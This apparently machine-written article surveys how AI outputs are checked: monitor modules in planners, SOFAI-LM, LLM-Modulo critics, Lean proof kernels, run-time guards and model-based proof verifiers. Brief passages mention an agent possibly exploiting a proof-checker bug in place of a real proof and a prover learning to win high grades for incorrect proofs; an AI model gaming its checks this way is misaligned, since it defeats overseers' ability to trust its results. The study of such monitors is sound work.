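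The Monitor is the same model as the Actor, but its task is far easier. The Actor has to find a move that will help several steps later. The Monitor's prompt contains everything it needs to judge one proposed move, including the current lists, the two rules and examples that reduce the judgment to simple arithmetic. The Monitor finds the number's position in its list, confirms that this is the last position, and compares the number with the largest one in the destination list. The prompt leaves out the final goal and the Actor's reasons, so nothing in it makes an illegal shortcut look attractive.

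Mixing the checks into the plan worked less well. The chain-of-thought prompt included examples that explained why a number was in the way, but 22% of the moves GPT-4 proposed were illegal.

A short conventional program could apply both rules without error and with very little computation. But a language model can take its rules in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a new checker for each task. Reliability then depends on the model used. When the researchers built the planner from the smaller Llama3-70B, it solved 50% of the three-disk problems, and 2% of its moves were illegal, either because the Monitor missed them or because the ten rounds ran out.

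A monitor that checks only whether moves are legal can still approve useless ones. Mondal and colleagues examined a run in which the full planner failed on 6 of the 24 problems, and found no mistakes by the Monitor. In all six, the Actor had at some point failed to propose a helpful move and the Evaluator had failed to choose one. In five, the planner returned to a position it had already visited. The Monitor caught every illegal move, but it had no instructions to judge whether a move made progress.

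This also limits where the design will work. In a Microsoft Research talk on the planner, Easterbrook and Momennejad give planning a trip and enforcing safety rules as examples of tasks that need multi-step reasoning. A prompted Monitor could work for safety rules that someone has written down in full. But planning a trip also depends on facts, such as whether a particular train still runs, and the Monitor, as another copy of the same model, may have the same outdated information.

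This checking takes a lot of computation. The planner made about 149 calls to GPT-4 for each three-disk problem and generated about 14,500 tokens, nearly half of them from the Monitor. A chain-of-thought answer took one call and about 420 tokens. Storing and reusing repeated results cut the planner's calls to 42 and its output to about 2,800 tokens. This version solved 77% of the problems.

Extra calls alone do not explain the gain. *Tree-of-thought*, an existing search method that also uses several prompted roles, made about 46 calls per problem and solved only 6% of problems on average. But Mondal and colleagues did not test the simplest way to use the same number of calls, which is to have GPT-4 write many complete plans and have a program run each one to see whether it works.

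### Fast and slow thinking as a design

SOFAI-LM draws on a different part of psychology, dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the distinction famous in 2011, but psychologists still argue about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises two objections. Keren and Schul point out that the supposed features of each system don't always occur together in experiments, since a process can be fast but deliberate, or slow but automatic. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that both kinds of judgment follow rules, which differ only in complexity and in how easily they come to mind.

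Booch and colleagues introduced SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", in 2021. It contains fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason about the problem at hand, and a supervisor called the metacognitive module. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) sets out how the supervisor chooses between the two kinds of solver.

A fast solver always goes first and returns an answer with a confidence level. The supervisor accepts the answer at once if there is too little time or memory to do more, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise it makes a more careful comparison. Let R₁ be the reward that past experience predicts for the fast solver's answer, c the solver's confidence in it, and R₂ the reward expected from the slow solver. The supervisor calls the slow solver only if:

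R₂ − cR₁ > expected cost of running the slow solver

If R₁ is 10, c is 0.6 and R₂ is 9, the slow solver should add 3, so it runs only if its expected cost is below 3.

The supervisor in this scheme relies on the fast solver's confidence and on records of earlier problems rather than testing the answer, so it can accept a wrong answer that comes with high confidence. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also assume that the system has already encountered exactly the same problem often enough to estimate the rewards. They reported no results but described two versions in progress, one for finding a path across a grid and one for planning. A later version paired a language-model planner with a conventional planning program and did better overall than any single solver.

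Researchers still use the scheme. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) applies it to planning movements and notes that the slow solver's solutions can train the fast one, so the system needs the slow one less often. Other designs from 2026 apply the same theory quite differently. In *SOMA* (2026), a fast model monitors a slow one as it reasons, reversing SOFAI's order. *Think²* (2026) has a language model sort questions into easy and hard before the same model answers them, so its controller has no answer to check.

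The theory therefore leaves the main engineering choices open. *Know When to Trust the Skill* (2026) is more modest and explicitly disclaims biological fidelity. It borrows the finding that people judge their own learning better after a short delay than immediately after studying, and has an AI agent make a quick trial before deciding whether to load a full set of instructions.

### SOFAI-LM

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) changes SOFAI so that the supervisor tests each answer and returns failures to the fast solver with comments. The fast solver is an ordinary language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model. If the fast solver has not succeeded after a fixed number of rounds, or has stopped improving, the supervisor passes the problem to the slow solver.

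One of their two tasks was graph colouring. The supervisor scores a colouring by the share of connections, or edges, whose ends differ:

C = edges whose ends have different colours / all edges

In one example from the paper, the model gave both ends of one edge the same colour in a graph with 12 edges. The colouring scored 11/12, or about 0.92, and the supervisor rejected it because only a score of 1 counts as a solution. The supervisor's comments list the conflicting pairs and can include a solved example. For instance, after a model gave three mutually connected points the same colour, the supervisor supplied a correct colouring of those three.

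The other task was repairing programs from DebugBench, a collection of programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The supervisor submitted each repair to LeetCode, a website for programming practice, which ran it on hidden tests. If the repaired program failed, LeetCode returned an input the program had handled wrongly, along with the program's output and the correct output.

Khandelwal and colleagues generated 100 graphs for each size they tested, from 5 to 25 points, with widely varying numbers of edges. They also used the Python and C++ programs from DebugBench. All the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the fast model was IBM's Granite 3.3 with its reasoning mode switched off, and the reasoning model was a version of DeepSeek R1.

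| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring solvable graphs of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Repairing Python programs | 37% | 70% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

Success kept rising as the researchers increased the limit from 5 rounds to 10 and then 15, but the first five rounds brought the largest gain. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Rossi suggests that one or two rounds are often enough. The paper does not report results for limits that low.

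The best way to escalate depended on the task. On graph colouring, the reasoning model did best when it received only the original problem, without the failed attempts, but on program repair including them helped. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a bug usually needs a local change, so most of a failed repair is still useful, whereas fixing one conflict in a graph can mean recolouring all of it. Adnan and Kuhn's advice to clear the conversation after a few failed repairs suggests that old attempts can eventually make results worse in programming too.

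The paper is inconsistent about speed, describing the reasoning model as faster on average and, in the same paragraph, the feedback loop as using much less time. Results for individual pairs of models show that either can be faster. Granite in reasoning mode was faster than the feedback loop on graphs of up to 15 points, but slower on graphs of 20 and 25. A Qwen reasoning model was faster than the loop but solved far fewer graphs. The complete SOFAI-LM system was faster than DeepSeek R1 on the two largest graph sizes and faster than the reasoning models on program repair, though only slightly in one pairing. The claim that it saves time therefore holds for larger graphs and program repair, but not for small graphs.

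### Where SOFAI-LM's advantage comes from

Khandelwal and colleagues attribute these gains to metacognition, but their metacognitive module counts edges exactly in one task and uses a set of hidden tests in the other. The hidden tests provide the correct output for an input that the program gets wrong, information that a person repairing a program often lacks. The same tests also determine whether the final repair counts as a success, much as in Arimbur's repair experiments.

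The comparison was also uneven because SOFAI-LM's fast model could make up to 15 attempts, with precise comments after each failure, while the reasoning model on its own received no comments. Khandelwal and colleagues did not test the reasoning model with the same feedback loop, so their comparison cannot separate the value of the comments from the value of combining a fast model with a slow one. They also did not let the fast model make 15 independent attempts and submit whichever one passed the check. They had set the models to always choose the most probable token, so repeating a question would normally have produced the same answer.

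On the largest graphs, the slow reasoning model seems to have contributed almost nothing. The best version of the feedback loop solved 42% of them, the same share as the complete system with escalation. This is unsurprising, since the reasoning model can solve only 2% by itself. The results also do not depend on having two different models. With Granite in both roles, SOFAI-LM repaired more than twice as many programs as Granite's reasoning mode did alone.

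These results are good evidence for giving a language model accurate information about its mistakes, but weak evidence for a brain-like layout. LLM-Modulo, a framework that pairs language models with exact checkers, uses essentially the same loop and does not need dual-process theory to justify it. The way the supervisor presents its information also matters. On graph colouring, comments that gave each conflict its own line worked better than the same content on a single line, and keeping a full record of past attempts in the fast model's prompt reduced its success. These findings are useful for writing feedback, but they don't follow from dual-process theory.

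The Modular Agentic Planner provides better evidence that a separate monitor helps. Its Monitor had only rules that the Actor also had, and no correct answers, yet removing the Monitor made illegal moves common. Splitting the work between calls therefore helped GPT-4 use an ability it already had.

### Reasoning models

That benefit may be smaller with the reasoning models of 2026, which can propose a move, notice that it breaks a rule and try another without a separate module. A three-disk Tower of Hanoi never needs more than seven moves, so current models probably have little room to improve on it. The planner's published ablation covers only GPT-4.

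SOFAI-LM has been tested only against small reasoning models from 2025, and no independent group appears to have replicated its results. Its advantage could easily disappear against a much stronger reasoning model on graphs of 25 points, which an ordinary search program can colour almost instantly. An exact check should remain useful for longer, since even GPT-6 Astra needed one to complete Zhao and colleagues' long chains of arithmetic reliably. A reasoning model that still makes mistakes on larger graphs could benefit from the edge count in the same way, whether or not a fast model tries the problem first.

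## Checkers that are exact within a specification

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proposal that breaks its stated specification. SOFAI-LM's edge count is sound because it never accepts a colouring in which two connected points have the same colour. A sound checker has a miss rate of zero, so every answer it accepts meets the specification, however weak the generator is.

A checker is *complete* if it accepts every proposal that meets the specification, which makes its false alarm rate zero. The edge count is both sound and complete. Researchers also call a whole system complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. This is much harder to achieve, because even a perfect checker can only pass what the generator proposes.

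### Planning with exact critics

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed *LLM-Modulo*, a general design of this kind for planning. They had found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for a set of standard planning problems ran without errors and reached the goal. They argued that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at guessing candidates. In their design, outside programs called critics accept or reject each candidate. The system's soundness comes from the critics, and its completeness depends on whether the model ever produces a workable plan.

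*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four scheduling tasks. The hardest was Travel Planner, a set of 180 requests, such as one for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The prompt supplies the available flights, restaurants and rooms, and the model writes an itinerary in a format a program can read.

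A format critic first confirms that the itinerary is readable and has every required field. Constraint critics then test its content. In one example, they found that GPT-4o-mini had booked a room whose minimum stay was longer than the visit and chosen an invalid breakfast for the third day. A controller merges such errors into one message and sends it to the model with the original request and the rejected itinerary. The loop stops when every critic accepts the itinerary or after 10 rounds.

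The table gives the share of requests that ended in a correct plan, for two leading models of 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

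The system could not accept an itinerary that broke a coded constraint, because its critics were the benchmarks' own grading code. But it delivered plans for only 43 of the 180 travel requests with GPT-4o as the generator, and for 45 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although people can solve all 180.

Even with comments on its mistakes, GPT-4o produced a plan for only 23.9% of requests. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.3% chance of success, would have produced one for about 58%, so GPT-4o must have kept failing on the same requests. On the longest trips, through ten cities, the critics raised its score from 0 to only 6 out of 200. But on the hardest meeting and calendar problems, both models gained about as much as they did overall, or more.

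Some changes to the loop helped the model find more plans. When a critic rejected a room, Gundawar and colleagues tried deleting it from the list in the next prompt so the model could not choose it again. In a separate run, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on Travel Planner from 21.1% to 36.1%, though it barely helped GPT-4o-mini. On Calendar Scheduling, asking GPT-4o-mini for several candidates at each step raised its success rate from 61.6% to 87.4%, close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Listing the clashes worked better than only stating that the proposed time was unsuitable, but reporting just the first error helped about as much as reporting them all. Including up to about ten earlier failures in the prompt also helped, whereas a full record of past attempts had made SOFAI-LM's fast model worse at graph colouring. These changes did not affect the guarantee, because the critics stayed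 the same.

The specifications caused problems even in these well-defined tasks. The original checker for Calendar Scheduling compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some problems had several valid meeting times. It was sound but incomplete, and Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite it. In Meeting Planning, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic they describe checks only that each planned meeting can take place, so it would accept a plan to meet one friend when there was time for five.

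### Planning since 2024

Planning researchers soon disputed how necessary these critics were. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argued that external verifiers make a system much more expensive to build and run, and that a better prompting method could beat some of the results obtained with them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still described language models' planning ability as contested, citing persistent failures on classical benchmarks.

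Another response is to let a conventional program do the planning. *SokoBench* (2026) tests reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In one version, people wrote and verified a formal description of the game's rules, and the reasoning model only has to describe the particular puzzle in the same formal language. A validator checks that the model's description is well formed, and a planning program then finds the shortest solution. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason by itself.

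It also moves the likely error from the plan to the description. If the model puts a box on the wrong square, the description can still be well formed, and the planner will return a correct plan for a different puzzle. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), which studies robots, guards against this in one experiment by testing the plan against a trusted description. Outside an experiment, if a trusted description already existed, there would be little reason to have a model write one.

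### Proof assistants

Mathematicians can also use exact checkers if they write their proofs in enough detail. A *proof assistant* is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean is widely used, and its main library, Mathlib, contains 2.5 million lines of definitions and theorems.

A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m. The proof has to name k + m as the whole number that gives the sum when doubled, then derive 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) from the rules of arithmetic. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks each step and rejects a proof that skips one, even if any mathematician would find the gap trivial. It therefore rejects many correct arguments until someone fills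 in the details, which language models have become good at doing.

Scores on PutnamBench show how much the newer models have changed the results of such a loop. PutnamBench has 672 problems from an American university mathematics competition, already stated in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) collects the scores of systems from the past two years.

| System | Effort | Problems proved |
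|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At most 10 tool calls | 4.2% |
| AxProverBase, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 tool calls | 54.3% |
| Aleph, with GPT-5.2 | $100 spending cap | 74.4% |
| Aleph, with GPT-5.2 | $1,400 spending cap | 99.4% |

These systems differ in model, design and budget, so the table cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of more attempts. But two rows use the same model, and raising its budget increased the number of proofs from 500 to 668. At the higher cap, Aleph spent an average of $68 per problem. LLM-Modulo's main weakness was that most travel requests got no plan, and this was therefore due more to the generators and budgets of 2024 than to the design. Zhou and colleagues found that a fallible monitor tends to miss more errors as the generator improves, but Lean applies the same standard for a valid proof however good the generator is.

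In November 2026, AI systems used this kind of checking on a problem that had been open since the 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing n entries from an n × n table, with exactly one in each row and column, gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

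A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant can be computed in around n³ operations, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps, meaning at most a fixed power of n. It is an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem.

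On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's proof gives a similar bound with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Since nᵏ equals exp(k log n), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n.

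Both proofs come with Lean versions. Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Aaronson, a complexity theorist, considers the Lean check much stricter than what journals normally demand. People can also run it on the day a proof appears, without first understanding the argument.

### Errors in the checker itself

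A kernel is software, and a bug in it could make it accept a false proof. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel has had such bugs, some of which allowed a proof that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from 0 = 1, so one bug of this kind would defeat the guarantee.

AI has made bugs in proof checkers a more urgent problem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and similar checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless told to.

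Lean's developers responded with several separate kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may have faults, so Breitner also had an AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

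On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had obtained the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's models. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independent kernels accepted the proof, one of them in less than half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

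Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. This record is short, since most of the results were only weeks or months old. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, several independent kernels agree, which leaves very little room for doubt.

### Does the formal statement mean the right thing?

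A kernel can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which in Lean includes 0. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

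This slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no number meets both conditions, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

In practice, a more common problem is a correct Lean theorem that is weaker than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for around 38 did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

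Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with its informal version by reading both. This is much harder when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The Lean statement that the company Axiom's system proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but weaker evidence that it isn't too easy.

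Most of this difficulty did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The 17 million lines could still have proved something subtly different, so two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's version and found them identical.

When no vetted statement exists, a *faithfulness judge* can compare the formal version with the original text. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built one into *Theo*, their system for translating research papers into Lean. The judge first deletes all comments from the code, because a comment describing what the code was supposed to do could mislead it. Two different language models then each make a blind comparison and a direct one. In the blind comparison, the model translates the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original, then looks for conditions that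 appear in only one of the two texts. In the direct comparison, the model compares the code itself with the original. A final model reviews every difference, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the translation.

A translation can differ from the original without being wrong. One paper that Theo translated states a theorem for any positive whole number t but divides by log t, which is zero when t is 1, so Theo's version excludes that case. A judge has to recognise this as a sensible repair, but the same kind of extra condition elsewhere could remove the hard part of a theorem.

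Theo has another test for new definitions. Before using one, it writes down several well-known facts that should follow from it and tries to prove them. If the proofs fail, the definition may be wrong. A separate tool makes sure that the proof-writing part of the system has not changed the statement to make it easier to prove.

The judge still lacks the certainty of a kernel, because it consists of language models reading ordinary language. For the seven research papers they translated, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also had human experts check each statement. The exact part of the system was strict enough to find an error that peer review had missed. Theo produced a counterexample to a lemma in a published combinatorics paper, so the paper's proof does not work as written, although the main theorem may still be true.

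### Software tests

Most software has no formal proof, so programmers rely on tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. If the expected outputs are right, a correct program passes every test, so the test suite is complete. It is not sound, because it covers only some of the possible inputs.

Suppose a fault affects one input in a thousand. The chance that k randomly chosen tests all miss it is 0.999ᵏ, which is about 90% for 100 tests and about 5% for 3,000. Programmers do better by deliberately choosing awkward inputs, such as an empty list, but they can only choose cases they think of.

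This is why the public checks in Rykhtik's 2026 experiment rejected no correct programs but accepted many wrong ones. Theo's trial proofs have the same limitation, because a faulty definition can satisfy every familiar fact that someone thought to test but fail on another.

Some programs can be checked for all inputs at once, by proving that they meet a formal specification. The Rust version of con-leche shows that AI can now do this for important code. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that a failed attempt can also yield a *counterexample*, a specific input that breaks the program, which the model can use in its next attempt. But someone has to state exactly what the program should do on every input, which is much more work than listing a few inputs and their correct outputs.

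### Guards for complex controllers

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models with physical machines, where the controller that flies or drives best may be too complicated to verify. In *run-time assurance*, a simple verified monitor watches the machine and switches control to a simpler, safe controller before the complex one can cause an accident. The best-known version, from the 1990s, is the *Simplex architecture*.

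The monitor does not need to judge whether the complex controller's plan is a good one. It only has to establish that the safe controller could still prevent harm if it took over now. Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of a simple guard is automatic emergency braking, which uses a basic sensor such as radar and a few laws of vehicle dynamics. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate b. The distance it needs to stop is:

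d = vt + v² / 2b

At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 62 metres. The guard must brake before a stationary obstacle is closer than that, whatever the main driving system commands. This rule is short enough for an engineer to verify thoroughly.

The rule also depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs nearly 120 metres to stop, and a guard set for dry conditions would act far too late. Engineers therefore certify a guard for a narrow set of conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

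Simple guards also raise false alarms. Emergency braking may stop a car sharply for an obstacle that the driving system was about to steer around, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate system between the driving system and the emergency system. In their example, the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, which would make the emergency system brake hard at the last moment. The intermediate system, which uses machine learning but builds its own picture of the road, could treat the object as possibly dangerous and change lanes earlier. Nobody can verify the intermediate system, but the guarantee does not depend on it, because the emergency system can still brake if the intermediate system fails.

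A more capable guard could check every manoeuvre against the car's own map of nearby people and vehicles, but its checks would be sound only if that map was accurate. If the cameras failed to detect a pedestrian, the guard would approve driving through where the pedestrian was standing. Similarly, if a model describes a Sokoban puzzle wrongly, a planner can still solve the puzzle as described.

The pattern also works for some AI agents. A few lines of code can stop an agent that handles payments from sending more than a set amount, and refusing the payment is usually a safe alternative. A safe alternative is harder to find for an agent that is halfway through moving a company's files, since stopping there could leave both copies incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby see a more basic difficulty with general-purpose language models, which is that developers do not know where people will use the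 models and so cannot list the hazards in advance. In their view, guards for broad properties such as ethics or legality can only be weak.

### The cost of a specification

Every exact checker needs someone to write down what counts as correct. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that this can take substantial work, and that using a simulator instead of a verifier does not avoid it, because someone has to write the simulator too.

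Language models can do part of this work. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their scheduling tasks, the critics needed only small corrections, mainly to syntax and function calls, to match the benchmarks' own. A new task would have no existing critic to compare against, so a model-written critic might omit a constraint and pass plans that violate it.

Formal mathematics gives some idea of the costs when nobody has yet written the formal definitions and statements. At list prices, the computation for Theo's seven papers would have cost between about $440 and $4,500 per paper, including definitions, statements and proofs. This is affordable for an important theorem, but too much for most everyday questions.

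For many tasks, no one can write a complete specification. Travel Planner's critics can check that a hotel is in the supplied data and that the trip stays within budget, but an itinerary could pass every check and still be exhausting or unsuitable for a family with small children. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar point about essays, which have no formal measure of quality, so it is hard to tell whether a critic's comments have improved the text. LLM-Modulo allows critics of style and preference alongside the exact ones, but these have to be people or other fallible models.

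## Language models that check other language models

Developers usually use a second language model as the monitor when no exact checker can tell whether a proof in English is valid, whether a set of articles supports an answer, or whether a user would have agreed to a particular command. How they build the monitor and what they let it see affect how many errors it misses and how much good work it rejects.

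### How developers make a checking model

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model to look for errors. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and this caught three false claims. The evidence is a single worked example in a draft paper, and a person still had to sort through the objections.

Developers can also train a checker on labelled answers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by whether its final number was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. For each new problem, the system submitted the solution that the second model scored highest. These labels are easy to produce automatically, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Someone who simplifies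 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes correctly gets 1/4, and a label based on the answer would teach the checker to approve the method. This kind of labelling also doesn't work for proofs, because they have no final number to compare.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label each step of a solution instead. A checker trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and could also point to the step that went wrong. But labelling steps takes skilled people a lot of time, so developers often create errors on purpose. For CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 that comments on code, OpenAI had people insert bugs and describe them, so that the trainers knew what a good comment should mention. Reviewers mostly preferred CriticGPT's comments to ChatGPT's, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT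 reported fewer of these imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

False reports have remained a central problem. OpenAI says it designed a later code reviewer to make fewer of them, even though it would find somewhat fewer bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that makes too many false reports. Letting the reviewer search the whole codebase and run the code helped it find more bugs and make fewer false reports.

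### Judging each step

A checker that judges steps usually accepts an answer only if every step passes. This makes errors harder to miss, but the chance of rejecting a valid answer grows with the number of steps. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of one another. A valid 50-step proof then passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the checker rejects about 40% of such proofs.

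A second check can re-examine every step that the first one rejects. If it overturns nine in ten of the mistaken rejections and one in ten of the correct ones, the false alarm rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 95% of valid 50-step proofs pass. This makes the monitor far more usable, but it also misses some more errors. If the first check caught 90% of real errors, the two together catch 81%.

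In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a checker of this kind on 21 AI-written proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The proofs answer problems from First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians built from their own research. The checker, which runs on Codex, splits a proof into small deductions and tries to write each one out in full. For each deduction, it lists what the proof has already established and which outside results the deduction uses. Each outside result needs its own proof or a precise citation.

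The checker marks a step as verified only when the written-out version has no gap, and as flawed only if it can point to a definite mistake, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. A separate prompt is then used to check whether that mistake is real. The checker rejects a proof when it confirms a flaw or when five rounds in a row bring no progress.

Sun compared it with three simpler checkers and ran each one three times. The table gives the average number of correct verdicts.

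| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judging the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex judging the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex judging one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level checker | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The step-level checker was right on 18 proofs and the better whole-proof checker on 16. A checker that read one sentence at a time without the lists was also right on 18, so the lists did not improve the total, although they may have helped with one flawed proof that all three simpler checkers accepted. Sun attributes such misses to false mathematics that is unfamiliar to the model and written in a rigorous style.

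The three false alarms came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two valid proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix. The checker flagged them because the problem's wording allows those entries to be zero, but specialists take them to be positive.

Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a low miss rate. A checker that missed a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The 21 proofs cover at most ten problems, so several test the same mathematics. The three repeated runs gave identical verdicts, which shows that the checker is consistent, but they add no new proofs to the sample.

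In an extra test by Sun, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", with no step-by-step procedure. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of the problems. This is plausible, and Sun discarded runs of the step-level checker whose logs showed similar exposure. But these results cannot rule out that a short, well-worded prompt to a good model works better than the step-level checker.

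### Generate, verify and revise

Several systems for mathematical research have a checker review each draft and use its objections to guide the next one. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and grades it. DeepSeek used the grades to train the model that writes the proofs, which creates a risk that the model learns to get high grades for incorrect proofs. At first, the verifier could give the right grade while citing faults that did not exist, so DeepSeek trained another checker to judge whether the cited faults were real.

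Google DeepMind's Aletheia (2026) writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, checks it, and then revises it or starts again. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that Aletheia solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A majority of expert assessors accepted its solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems. Its loop can still miss errors, since Aletheia wrote the flawed proof that all three of Sun's simpler checkers accepted.

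Liu helped build a similar open-source system called Rethlas. Its generator keeps a record of everything it has tried, so it does not repeat failed approaches. Its verifier starts afresh with each draft and sees only the draft and its references. Liu compares the two to an author and a referee, because authors tend to believe their own proofs. In three runs on a hard problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), the verifier rejected every draft, so the user got no proof but presumably avoided a wrong one.

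To help the verifier, Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full every outside theorem it uses, but this rule once caused an error. One proof used a theorem from a copyrighted book, and quoting it would have meant reproducing protected text. The generator instead cited a freely available survey, whose version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed. The finished proof still contained the faulty citation.

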